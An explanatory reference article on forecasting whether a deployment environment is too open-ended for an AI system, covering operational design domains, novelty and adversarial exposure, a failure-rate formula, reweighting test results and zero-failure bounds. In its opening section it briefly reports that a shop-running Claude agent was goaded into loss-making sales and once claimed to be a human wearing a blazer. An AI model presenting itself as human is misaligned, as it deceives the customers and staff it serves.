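# Predicting in advance whether a deployment environment is too open-ended for an AI system

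## What makes an environment too open for a system

Companies and public bodies usually test an AI system under conditions they control, such as a fixed set of questions, a simulator or a closed track, before they release it. In its deployment environment, they no longer control which cases it has to handle. Computer scientists call such an environment open-ended, or an "open world", when nobody can list beforehand everything the system will encounter there. To predict whether an environment is too open-ended for a given system, an assessor estimates before release how often the system will fail there and compares the estimate with the failure rate that is acceptable. The methods come from vehicle safety, statistics, machine learning research on unfamiliar inputs, and the testing of language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model act through tools such as a web browser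 or a bank account.

In one example, Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, had several language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with a net worth of $2,217.93, compared with $844.05 for a person who ran the same business, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the two companies also had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Staff goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, according to Anthropic's follow-up on *Project Vend* (2025).

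A good score in the simulation did not predict that colleagues would haggle for fun, although one shop over one month is a small sample, and the real and simulated businesses differed in more than realism. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version of the simulation that adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

Recent models show similar contrasts, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that Claude Fable 5 turned $1 million into $47.15 million in its best run of a simulated 500-day start-up. Andon Labs then gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five real businesses each, with $1,000 per business. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss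 of $89 and no sales. Few businesses of any kind turn a profit in their first 77 hours, so the losses alone prove little.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) asks whether people could have anticipated a failure, as opposed to explaining it afterwards, and makes this the central question for AI systems in general. For the office shop, the question is what anyone could have known before it opened. An assessor faces a narrower version, which is how much one can say about a system's failures in a particular place, given the system, its test results and a description of that place.

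### Environment, tests and stakes

People who call an environment open-ended may mean that it is varied, changes a lot and contains many other agents, that the system's tests left much of it out, or that mistakes there have serious consequences. An environment can easily have one of these properties without the others, and an assessor measures each in a different way.

Variety, change and other agents are features of the environment, and they make the work harder for almost any system. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) isolates part of this effect. Its benchmark gives language-model agents the familiar task of calling outside software, but makes that software as messy as it tends to be in practice. Irrelevant information cut performance by 27.3% on average, and several complications together cut it by up to 63.2%.

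An environment can differ widely from a system's tests even when nobody is trying to fool the system. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a classifier that identifies freshwater insects so that biologists can judge the health of a stream. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa, and the classifier reached about 90% accuracy. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a net pulled through a stream may also bring up leaves and trash. The stream is open for this classifier because it can only assign what it sees to one of 54 taxa. The same stream would be much less open for a classifier trained and tested on all 1,200 species.

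*Openness* is how far an environment can present situations that a given system's tests did not cover, so it depends on both the system and its tests. A *novelty* is a situation of a kind absent from both the system's training and its tests, such as an insect from outside the 54 taxa. The *novelty rate* is the share of deployment cases that are novel.

A system can also perform worse in use than in tests without encountering anything new. The *operational profile* is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use, and the *test profile* is how often it occurs in the tests. If the two differ, the average test result is a poor guide to performance in use, even if the tests included every kind of situation. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data people used to build or test a system and the data it encounters in use, including both new kinds of cases and a changed mixture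 of familiar ones.

Test results can overstate or understate what an agent can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks overstate agents' abilities because developers now train agents on similar tasks and because benchmarks leave out messy, underspecified interactions. It also argues that an average score can hide the most an agent can do. Overstatement is the greater concern when forecasting failures.

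Agents that want the system to fail should be measured separately from other agents. *Adversarial exposure* is how many people or programs with this motive can reach the system's inputs, and how often they can try. The motive can be trivial. Amusement was enough for Anthropic's staff, who had little else to gain from a cheap tungsten cube.

*Stakes* are how much harm a failure does, how far it spreads and whether anyone can undo it. They determine the *tolerable failure rate*, which is the highest failure rate that is acceptable, whereas variety, change, hostility and gaps in the tests affect the actual rate. A program that identifies stoneflies and one that reads chest x-rays might err equally often, but people can accept fewer errors from the second. High stakes often bring high adversarial exposure, because valuable targets attract attackers. An assessor should count that effect under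 exposure.

In safety engineering, an *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work, and an *ODD exit* is the moment when conditions leave that domain. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

### Earlier accounts of learnable environments

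The idea that environments differ in how far anyone can learn to succeed in them is older than language models. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, sort environments by seven properties:

- whether the agent can observe everything relevant or only part of it;
- whether it acts alone or among other agents, who may compete with it;
- whether its actions have certain or chancy results;
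- whether each decision stands alone ("episodic") or affects later ones ("sequential");
- whether the environment changes while the agent deliberates;
- whether states, time and actions come in distinct steps or vary continuously;
- whether the agent or its designer knows the rules by which the environment works.

The hardest environment has the difficult value for every property on the list. Taxi driving comes close, and Russell and Norvig call it "extremely open-ended" because there is no limit to the novel combinations of circumstances. They add that the last property strictly describes the agent's or designer's knowledge, not the environment, which is close to saying that openness is relative to a system. The list is a coarse forecasting tool. Their table of examples gives medical diagnosis and refinery control the same entry in every column. The entries also depend on how the task is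 defined. Diagnosis is episodic if the job is to name a disease from a list of symptoms, but sequential if it includes ordering tests and monitoring treatment.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) give two conditions for trusting a human expert's intuition. The two psychologists came from rival schools, one sceptical of experts and one admiring, but they agreed on both conditions. The environment must have high validity, meaning that it offers dependable cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and the expert must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues. Fire commanders can often tell that a building is about to collapse because there are early signs, which they have learned from seeing many fires. Stock traders have no such signs to learn, since the price already reflects any public information. In a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its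 heat shielding, the cues may well exist, but nobody has had the chance to learn them.

Applying these two conditions to AI is an analogy, since a model trained on millions of documents learns cues differently from a nurse. The conditions still match the difference between a hard environment and one that the tests left out. Kahneman and Klein also give a reason to be cautious about judging validity in advance. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying experts' long-range political forecasts, it was not obvious how the experts would do, and it took fifteen years to become clear that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide either, because it often reflects how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is.

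The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's "stable-world principle" holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. His *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* (Behavioral Scientist, 2022) illustrates this with Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated flu-related doctor visits from search terms. It missed the 2009 swine flu, which broke out in spring, because its predictions were based on past data in which flu peaked in winter. After a revision, it overestimated visits in 100 of 108 weeks. Over eight years its mean error was 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for a rule that repeated the previous week's official figure. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because it uses a fresh official count every week, while Flu Trends worked from searches.

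In the interview *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives* (2023), Gigerenzer called the principle only "a first clue about what AI can do", and the behavior of language-model agents suggests he was right to be cautious. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café that Andon Labs handed to an agent. The agent set up electricity and internet, advertised for staff and secured permits for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it forgot the bread. If anything, the principle would have led us to expect trouble with the one-off, ill-defined work of opening a café and success with the routine restocking.

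The accounts by Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Klein, and Russell and Norvig help an assessor rank environments roughly, from a conveyor belt to a stock market. They give no numerical threshold and don't establish when an environment is too open for a particular system.

### Counting the failures

A threshold requires a failure rate to set against the tolerable one. The formula below is this reference's own bookkeeping device, not a result from the literature:

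F = Σ qᵢfᵢ + u·g + a·h, where Σ qᵢ + u + a = 1

F is the failure rate in deployment. For each tested kind of situation i, qᵢ is its share of deployment cases and fᵢ is the system's failure rate on it. u is the novelty rate, and g is the failure rate on novel cases. a is the share of hostile cases, and h is the failure rate under attack. A case that is both novel and hostile counts only toward a. Situations that appeared in training but not in the tests have no measured failure rate, so an assessor should test them or, to be safe, include them in u.

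An environment is too open for a system when F exceeds the tolerable failure rate, or when the assessor cannot bound one of the terms tightly enough to be useful. If at most one in ten thousand cases is novel, novel cases add no more than 0.01 percentage points to F, even if the system fails on all of them. If nobody knows u, the assessor needs evidence that g is low, which is hard to collect for situations that nobody has listed.

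The insect classifier must give one of its 54 answers for every specimen, so it is wrong about every novel one, and g is 1. Its failure rate on the familiar taxa is about 0.10, and a is zero because nobody attacks a stream survey. F is therefore 0.10(1 − u) + u, or 0.10 + 0.9u. If three specimens in ten came from outside the 54 taxa, the classifier would get 37% of the sample wrong. If the biologists could accept 15%, the stream would be too open once novel specimens passed about one in eighteen. (The three in ten and the 15% are invented; the rest follows from Dietterich's figures.) The number of missing species does not determine u, because a net catches mostly common insects, and 54 well-chosen taxa might cover most of a catch. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until someone dealt with the novel classes.

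The hostile term is the least reliable part of the formula, which treats a and h as fixed numbers even though an adversary chooses the cases. Suppose a system fails on one in a million random requests. A person who finds a request that makes it fail can send it repeatedly and share it with others, so h climbs towards 1 and a rises too. The frequency of past attacks then bounds neither a nor h. A bound has to come from something else, such as a limit on who can reach the system and how often they can try.

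F also depends on what counts as one case. An agent that fails on 1% of its steps, independently each time, will make at least one error in 63% of hundred-step jobs. In the café, the errors were probably not independent. A member of Andon Labs' staff guessed that the agent bought the same things again because its old orders had dropped out of its working memory. For sequential work like this, it makes sense to count a whole job or a whole week of trading as one case.

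The kinds of situation must be defined with the same care. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average but succeed in different combinations of fog and winding road. If one of them completed 95% of trips on straight roads and 30% on winding ones, and its testers used equal numbers of each, it would average 62.5%. In hill country, where nine trips in ten might follow winding roads, it would complete 36.5%. An assessor who treated driving as a single kind of situation would have expected 62.5% there too, but could have predicted the lower figure by separating straight roads from winding ones.

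## Writing down where the system is meant to work

Before an assessor can say which situations the tests missed, someone has to write down which situations the system is supposed to handle. Makers of self-driving vehicles have had the most practice at this, because their systems work on some roads and in some weather but not in others. Standard J3016, from the engineering standards body SAE International, formally defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which a driving automation system, or a single feature of one, is designed to work. The definition, which ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* quotes, includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

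That leaves open which conditions to list. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) supplies a list in its standard 34503. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) sorts conditions into three groups:

- *Scenery* is whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions, tunnels and road surfaces.
- *Environmental conditions* are weather, light, airborne particles and data connections.
- *Dynamic elements* are whatever moves, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself.

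Each group contains finer attributes, and the writer has to give an objective measure for every one. If a vehicle can cope only with light rain, its ODD should give the limit as 2.5 mm an hour. A limit can also include a duration, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes.

The ISO list grew out of PAS 1883, a specification that Khastgir wrote for the British standards body BSI, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) drops the material that the ISO standard replaced and is now a guide to using that standard. The 2020 edition is still useful for its examples, including one from the Capri project, which held an off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The table condenses the Capri specification and adds a column of conditions that are in Khastgir's full list but not in Capri's.

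| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded | Unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Space shared with people on foot or bicycle | Ordinary roads, parking areas | Bridges, pedestrian crossings |
| Surface | Wet ground, cracks, small depths of snow or standing water | Ice, floods, potholes, ruts, loose ground | Leaves, oil, mud |
| Weather and light | Wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, light or moderate snow, day and night | Anything beyond those limits | Fog, smoke, hail |
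| Others nearby | Vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorized traffic | None listed | Motor vehicles, such as a maintenance van |

Whether the vehicle may drive on fallen leaves in a park depends on how the specification treats conditions it doesn't mention. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes a restrictive definition, in which only the listed conditions are inside the domain, from a permissive one, in which everything is inside unless the writer rules it out. Unlisted wet leaves would stop the trial under a restrictive definition, but under a permissive one the vehicle would carry on, even if nobody had considered leaves. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the idea to farm machinery, mixes the two. It excludes any attribute the writer never mentions, but mentioning an attribute includes all its unmentioned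 sub-attributes. Taken literally, that rule would exclude fog from the Capri domain and include leaves, because the specification mentions surface conditions but not airborne particles.

ISO has a similar rule for broad terms. Permitting "rain" in an operational design domain (ODD) without a limit also permits a cloudburst, and naming a zone includes everything inside it except what the ODD explicitly excludes. For forecasting failures, the safer default is the restrictive reading, which treats unlisted conditions as outside the ODD, because probably nobody tested them.

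The Capri example also contains an inconsistency. Khastgir gives the specification twice, once as a checklist and once in sentences. The checklist allows snow and standing water only in small depths, but the sentences allow both at any depth. The checklist also rules out ice and floods, which the sentences don't mention. An engineer who received only the sentences could design for a wider domain than the checklist allows.

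An ODD describes a system, while ISO uses a separate term, the *target operational domain*, for the conditions where the system will work. A forecast depends on comparing the two. If the target domain contains conditions outside the ODD, the vehicle needs a fallback, such as coming to a safe stop. ISO is inconsistent about which domain is usually larger. It states in one passage that the target domain often exceeds the ODD, but in another it expects the ODD of any vehicle working there to cover the whole target domain, which makes more sense as a requirement than as an observation. ISO also concedes that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain.

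### From vehicles to general-purpose models

A road vehicle has one job, whereas the same language model may draft contracts, write code and answer medical questions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed an ODD for such models too. (The paper dates from March 2023 and reached arXiv in June 2026.) Khlaaf argues that assessing a general model's risks is infeasible without a stated operating envelope, because every application has its own hazards and there are too many applications to assess. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and they have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle.

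The argument is strongest for failure rates. A rate is calculated over a population of cases, and a model without a deployment has none, so the shares qᵢ in the formula for F have no values. The argument is weaker for questions about what a model can do at all, because a tester can find out whether a model will write working malware without knowing who will deploy the model.

Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: the application; the users and other people involved; the "vector", or part of the system through which harm can arise; the protected characteristics of the people affected, such as race or disability; and the assets at risk. The assessor goes through combinations of these and asks what could go wrong. In one example, a skin-cancer classifier learned from images that underrepresent some skin tones, so it is more likely to miss cancers in patients with those skin tones. This example combines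 health (the application), training data (the vector) and race (the protected characteristic).

This is a good way to find hazards, but it defines the boundary loosely. "Language" is on the list of protected characteristics, yet an assessor could complete the exercise without writing down which languages the system handles. Khlaaf also leaves the likelihood of each hazard outside the paper's scope.

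*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a boundary that testers can detect an agent crossing. A profile is a claim that one deployed agent works reliably within four limits: how much it does without human involvement, its ODD, the classes of action it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The claim applies to the deployment rather than the product, because an agent with read-only access to a test environment poses a different risk from the same agent with access to live accounts. The ODD covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure (which this reference counts under stakes). Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases, from mortgage origination to margin calls, and expect the list to grow.

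In this scheme, the tests also check whether the agent recognizes the boundary of its domain. When a request or situation lies outside that domain, the agent should halt, refuse or escalate, as the profile specifies. For example, a market-research agent should refuse to act on a margin call. If it acts, the claim about its domain is false. The tests therefore have to include cases near and beyond the boundary as well as ordinary work. Similarly, ISO says vehicles should reject attempts to switch on automated driving outside the ODD.

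One worked example is an agent that investigates money-laundering alerts at a retail bank. It may read records, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but an analyst has to approve before anyone closes the case. Its domain covers two patterns, rapid movement of funds and "structuring", in which people split up transactions to avoid reports. Terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and other jurisdictions are outside the domain. The claim expires after a month, or earlier if the model, tools, controls or patterns change. The proposal is a working draft without results from real deployments, and it lists as an open question which parts of a profile best predict incidents.

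*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the ODD mathematically as a certified subset of all the world states the agent could reach. The ODD has five dimensions: physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, context such as time of day, governance (who has authorized what), and social norms such as privacy. Before acting, the system estimates the current state and checks whether the estimate lies in the ODD. If it does, a further rule sets how autonomous the agent may be, which tools it may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint.

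In the running example, a care robot is told to visit three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. The corridor to another is poorly lit but still inside the domain if the robot moves slowly, so the system allows that visit at a limited speed. Checking conditions against the domain is the second of three layers. The first compares the plan with the user's intentions and the rules before the robot observes anything, and the third supervises the robot's movements.

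Unlike a checklist, an ODD defined as a set of whole states can exclude a combination of conditions even when each is acceptable separately. But the check relies on an estimate, so a robot that fails to detect the clinical procedure will classify itself as inside its domain. The paper argues for a design without testing it, and leaves open how to handle gradual change in the environment and several agents working together. W is also hard to define for an agent that answers email.

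### A sample domain for a language-model agent

The table below applies these ideas to an invented agent that handles refunds for a furniture shop. Anything not listed in the table is outside the domain. The last two columns show whether the shop can state a limit that someone could check, and whether the agent can detect which side of the limit it is on.

| Condition | Inside | Outside | Checkable limit? | Observable by the agent? |
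|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers with an order in the last 90 days | Everyone else, including shop staff | Yes | No: a login identifies an account, not a person |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds, email replies | Web browsing, any tool added later | Yes | Yes |
| Data: company records | The customer's orders, the returns policy | Staff files, other customers' orders | Yes | Yes |
| Data: customers' messages | Refunds and exchanges | Injury claims, legal threats | No: free text has no measurable edge | Yes |
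| Permissions | Refunds up to $50 alone, up to $200 with staff approval | Changing bank details, deleting records | Yes | Yes |
| Languages | English and Spanish | All others | Yes | Yes |
| Other agents | The courier's tracking agent | Customers' own shopping agents | Yes | No: an agent's email can look like a person's |

The permissions row should list what the agent's credentials allow. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the agent's credential also allows it to write. An entry such as "with staff approval" needs evidence too. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent by the autonomy it has in practice, which is more than the policy states.

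### Deriving the domain from data

Experts usually write an ODD early in development, when they may not know how conditions such as weather and landing speed depend on each other. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive one from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded condition is a point whose coordinates are measurements such as altitude and speed. Around each point xᵢ the method places a bell-shaped curve αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines the curves into a score for any new condition x:

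α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x))

If two recorded points each contribute 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The new condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The curves are wider where recorded points lie close together, so an isolated point has little influence beyond itself. If engineers also have examples of conditions outside the domain, the method narrows the most influential curves until those examples fall outside. To set the threshold, the engineers hold back some recordings and choose what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake.

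The researchers tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true operational design domain (ODD) they already knew. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But although the method was set to allow 10% of valid conditions to be wrongly excluded, it included only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The 10% allowance applies to conditions like those in the recordings, which had missed large parts of the true ODD.

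The method did handle gaps well. The researchers removed one region from the vertical data and checked how often each method wrongly admitted points from it. The smallest convex shape around the remaining data admitted 55% of them, compared with 4% for the new method. The new method's rate fell below 1% when it was given the region's points as examples of what to exclude.

A dense cluster of recordings shows where a system has often been, which could include unsafe places. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method keeps unsafe conditions in the domain if they were recorded and leaves out valid conditions that never occurred. They have not tested it on mislabeled data or on conditions that change between development and use, and an assessor most needs to know how it handles changing conditions. Results can also depend heavily on the width of the curves. In a synthetic test with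 five dimensions and sparse data, the derived and true domains overlapped by at most 3% of their combined volume with the default width and by up to 59% with another.

The method also needs numerical coordinates, such as altitude and speed. A customer's email must first be converted into numbers, and what counts as "nearby" then depends on the conversion. For now, data-derived domains seem best suited to machines with a modest number of sensors, as a check on what the experts wrote.

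### How a written domain goes wrong

The writers of an ODD can only list what occurs to them. An ODD for Anthropic's office shop might well have named the staff as customers, but it probably wouldn't have mentioned customers who haggle for fun. Standard lists help because they collect what earlier writers thought of. A driving team that works through Khastgir's list will at least consider mirages and volcanic ash. For deployed financial agents, Hsu and colleagues found no published standard for stating what an agent may do, in what context and under what controls.

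Listing a condition is of little use at run time if the system can't detect it. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether models that process images and text could recognize 232 road conditions, from lane markings to hail, using ten photographs of each. Given a plain list of labels, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 40% of the photographs correctly. Splitting the task among five expert roles with step-by-step instructions raised that to 73%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the same figure. On a second dataset with fewer, more common categories, the models found over 90% of the objects.

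Ünal and colleagues judged 73% too low for a vehicle to rely on, because a missed condition could let the system switch on where it shouldn't. The models are old by now, and newer ones may well do better. On the other hand, the researchers chose photographs that showed each condition clearly, mostly in daylight, so a camera on a moving car would have a harder task. False alarms matter too, since an unnecessary stop in dense traffic is itself dangerous. (Detecting ODD exits in operation is a subject of its own.)

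Combinations of conditions cause trouble even when the writers have listed every condition and the system can sense them all. The Capri specification allows wind of up to 15 m/s and rain of up to 10 mm/h, which are a near gale and heavy rain on Khastgir's scales. It permits both together, at night, on standing water. Khastgir warns developers to consider combined weather, and another of the examples allows motorways except in rain. ISO requires writers to record such dependencies, such as a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. But writers can only record the dependencies they know about, and an ODD with ten attributes and four permitted values for each allows about a million combinations.

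Software agents can combine permitted actions in a similar way. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, a second that constructs a transaction and a third that submits it. Together they can do something that none of them may do alone, so testers have to examine the whole group.

Finally, a domain can be so wide that it excludes nothing. Under ISO's standard, a fully automated "level 5" vehicle has an unlimited ODD. Some software platforms come close to this, such as one at the payments company Stripe that connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. Stripe's teams keep creating and changing agents on it. Hsu and colleagues call the domain of such platforms "open by construction" and think a profile of a whole platform would be "too broad to bind anything". A quick check is to ask the ODD's writers for a case that is likely to arise but falls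 outside it. If they can't think of one, the ODD won't help anyone decide what to test.

### Whether machine learning leaves anything to specify

Some people object that this step misunderstands machine learning, which engineers often use because they can't write a full specification. Nobody has a set of rules that picks out every pedestrian in every photograph, so it may seem odd to demand a specification of where a pedestrian detector works.

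But an ODD specifies the conditions of use, not the correct answers. A biologist who can't write rules for recognizing a stonefly from a photograph can still state which 54 taxa, which camera and which streams the classifier is for. Khlaaf's comparison with aircraft supports this, since regulators certify one design for stated conditions without first working out how to assess every possible vehicle.

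The objection still partly holds when a condition is as hard to define as the task. "A message about a refund" is as vague a category as "a pedestrian", so deciding whether a message is inside the domain may take another learned model, which makes its own mistakes. Bensalem and colleagues go further and say the possible failures of language-model agents are open-ended, so designers can't list them in advance.

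Designers can then limit actions instead of inputs. The furniture shop can't describe every email it will receive, but it can block the agent from refunding more than $50 on its own. Hsu and colleagues take this approach with platforms, whose profile would state only a ceiling on what any agent there can do. A ceiling reduces the harm from each mistake, so the shop can tolerate a higher failure rate. But it doesn't make the agent better at understanding emails, so it isn't by itself a reason to lower the estimate of F.

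### Signs of openness in the description

A written domain gives the assessor some evidence about openness before any testing. The simplest sign is the share of conditions that have no checkable limit or that the system can't observe. Three of the seven rows in the furniture shop's table fit this description, because customers' messages have no checkable limit and the agent can't reliably observe who its users are or whether another agent is writing to it. This share is rough, since merging the two data rows would make it three out of six. It is therefore better to name the rows as well as count them.

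An assessor can also ask two teams to describe the same deployment separately. Hsu and colleagues propose this as a test of their vocabulary, which passes if two institutions describe the deployment in the same words. Disagreement is also evidence about the environment, because if each team lists conditions that the other missed, there are probably more that both missed.

A description that quickly goes out of date is another sign that the environment is too open-ended. If the tools or the other agents change every week, the domain will soon differ from the one the testers saw. Where recordings exist, the assessor can also measure how much of the permitted domain they don't cover. In the collision-avoidance test, roughly half of the valid test conditions fell outside the domain derived from the data.

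These signs don't give a value for u, the novelty rate, because an ODD lists the conditions that may occur, not how often they occur. Assigning probabilities to those conditions is a separate task. For example, the furniture shop's customers could write about anything, but nearly all of them may write about late sofa deliveries.

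## Correcting test results for the conditions of deployment

If the furniture shop knows that most customers write about late deliveries, it can give more weight to its agent's test results on late deliveries. An assessor can make this correction after listing the kinds of situation, estimating how often each will occur and testing the system on all of them. The data for this are often incomplete. The shop might have thousands of real emails but no record of the right reply to each, or its tests might have produced no failures, which doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

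### Weighting results by how often situations occur

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the correction with a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs. The program recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its developer has promised a German customer 90% accuracy. Two testers try it on 1,000 photographs each. One picks 900 cats and 100 dogs, measures 94%, and would accept the program. The other picks 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86%, and would reject it.

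Germany has about three dogs for every four cats. Multiplying the accuracy on each animal by that animal's share gives 4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85%, or 90.7%. Either tester could have done this calculation, which is the first term of the formula for F, Σ qᵢfᵢ, written for successes instead of failures.

The shares have to come from outside the tests, and they can be wrong. Wiesbrock uses the number of pets in the country, but a street camera would probably photograph more dogs than cats, because people walk their dogs. The assessor doesn't need an exact figure, though. Accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points for every percentage point increase in the share of dogs, so the developer's promise holds as long as dogs appear in no more than half of the photographs.

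Reweighting also makes the result less precise. The first tester has only 100 photographs of dogs, and after the correction those 100 count for three-sevenths of the result. The 95% margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points either way, compared with 1.8 for 1,000 photographs in the German proportions. The corrected result is about as precise as one from 325 photographs in those proportions. Reweighting may still be worthwhile, since sorting old tests into kinds is usually easier than collecting new ones.

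The weights correct only for differences between kinds of situation, so a kind that is too broad causes the same problem as treating straight and winding roads as one kind. Wiesbrock's rule is to subdivide until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each kind. He admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources, and recommends subdividing as finely as is practical.

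A correctly weighted average can also hide failures that fall mostly on one group. Wiesbrock imagines a train whose detector must miss no more than one in 100 million people on the tracks. The detector misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, and the detector meets the requirement. To avoid hiding such failures, the assessor can apply the limit to each group separately and weight other conditions, such as weather, by how often they occur for that group.

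### Adding probabilities to the operational design domain

An ODD with ten attributes has about a million combinations, and nobody can look up the frequency of each one. Wiesbrock proposes a *probabilistically extended ontology*. An ontology is a structured description of the things that can occur in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. The extension assigns a probability to each part into which the description divides the domain. For example, if 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of dogs are black, the probability that a photograph shows a black dog is 1/7.

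For each property, the modeler states how often each value occurs, such as the share of days with strong wind. Ten properties with four values each need only 40 such numbers, so the modeler doesn't have to enter the million probabilities by hand. The modeler then uses simple functions with a few adjustable parameters to describe how properties depend on each other. For instance, temperatures tend to be higher in summer, and high-speed railway lines have no tight curves. An algorithm computes a joint distribution that matches these frequencies and dependencies, and testers draw test cases from it at random. Each combination therefore appears in the tests about as often as the model predicts it will in use.

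Wiesbrock builds part of such a model for driverless trains, covering weather, track, signals and road crossings. The report shows how to construct the model but doesn't compare its forecasts with the failures of a train in service. Wiesbrock cites his own earlier experiments, in which even a rough statistical model gave better results than combinatorial testing, the common practice of covering combinations of conditions regardless of how often they occur.

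Random test cases also make it possible to say when testing can stop. Let p₀ be the tolerable failure rate and p the lower rate that the developer expects. Wiesbrock takes the number of tests from a standard formula:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here α is the accepted risk of rejecting a system that is as good as the developer expects, and β is the accepted risk of passing one that fails at the rate p₀. The z values come from the normal distribution and equal 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With a tolerable rate of 1%, an expected rate of 0.5% and both risks at 5%, the formula gives about 3,100 tests. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it gives about 315,000. A second rule bases the number of tests on the desired precision of the estimate. Measuring a failure rate of around 0.5% to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 4,800 tests.

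None of this helps with a situation that has no tests. Suppose one photograph in 200 shows a hairless cat and the testers used none. The failure rate on hairless cats is then zero failures divided by zero tests, and no weight can turn that into an estimate. As with novel cases, the assessor can only cap what they add to F, here at 0.5 percentage points, which is harmless for a customer who accepts 10% errors but leaves the question open for one who accepts 0.1%. Counting them as ordinary cats would produce a number, but only by assuming what the tests were supposed to find out. (Kinds of situation that nobody has listed raise a further problem, because their share is unknown too.)

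### When the tests produced no failures

For the worst failures, such as a death or an emptied bank account, a developer will normally release a system only if the tests produced none. The *rule of three* then puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n independent tests. A system that fails on a fraction f of cases passes all n tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 1%, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty.

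The best-known application is a calculation by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause deaths at no more than this rate, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Estimating the rate itself to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A company can hardly drive that far before release, so it needs evidence other than a count of deaths, such as simulations or rates of minor collisions.

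The rule of three is reliable only when its assumptions hold. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the assumptions in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The standard requires more than 100 tests with no failures. The tests must also match the mixture of cases in operation and be independent of one another, and every failure must be detectable.

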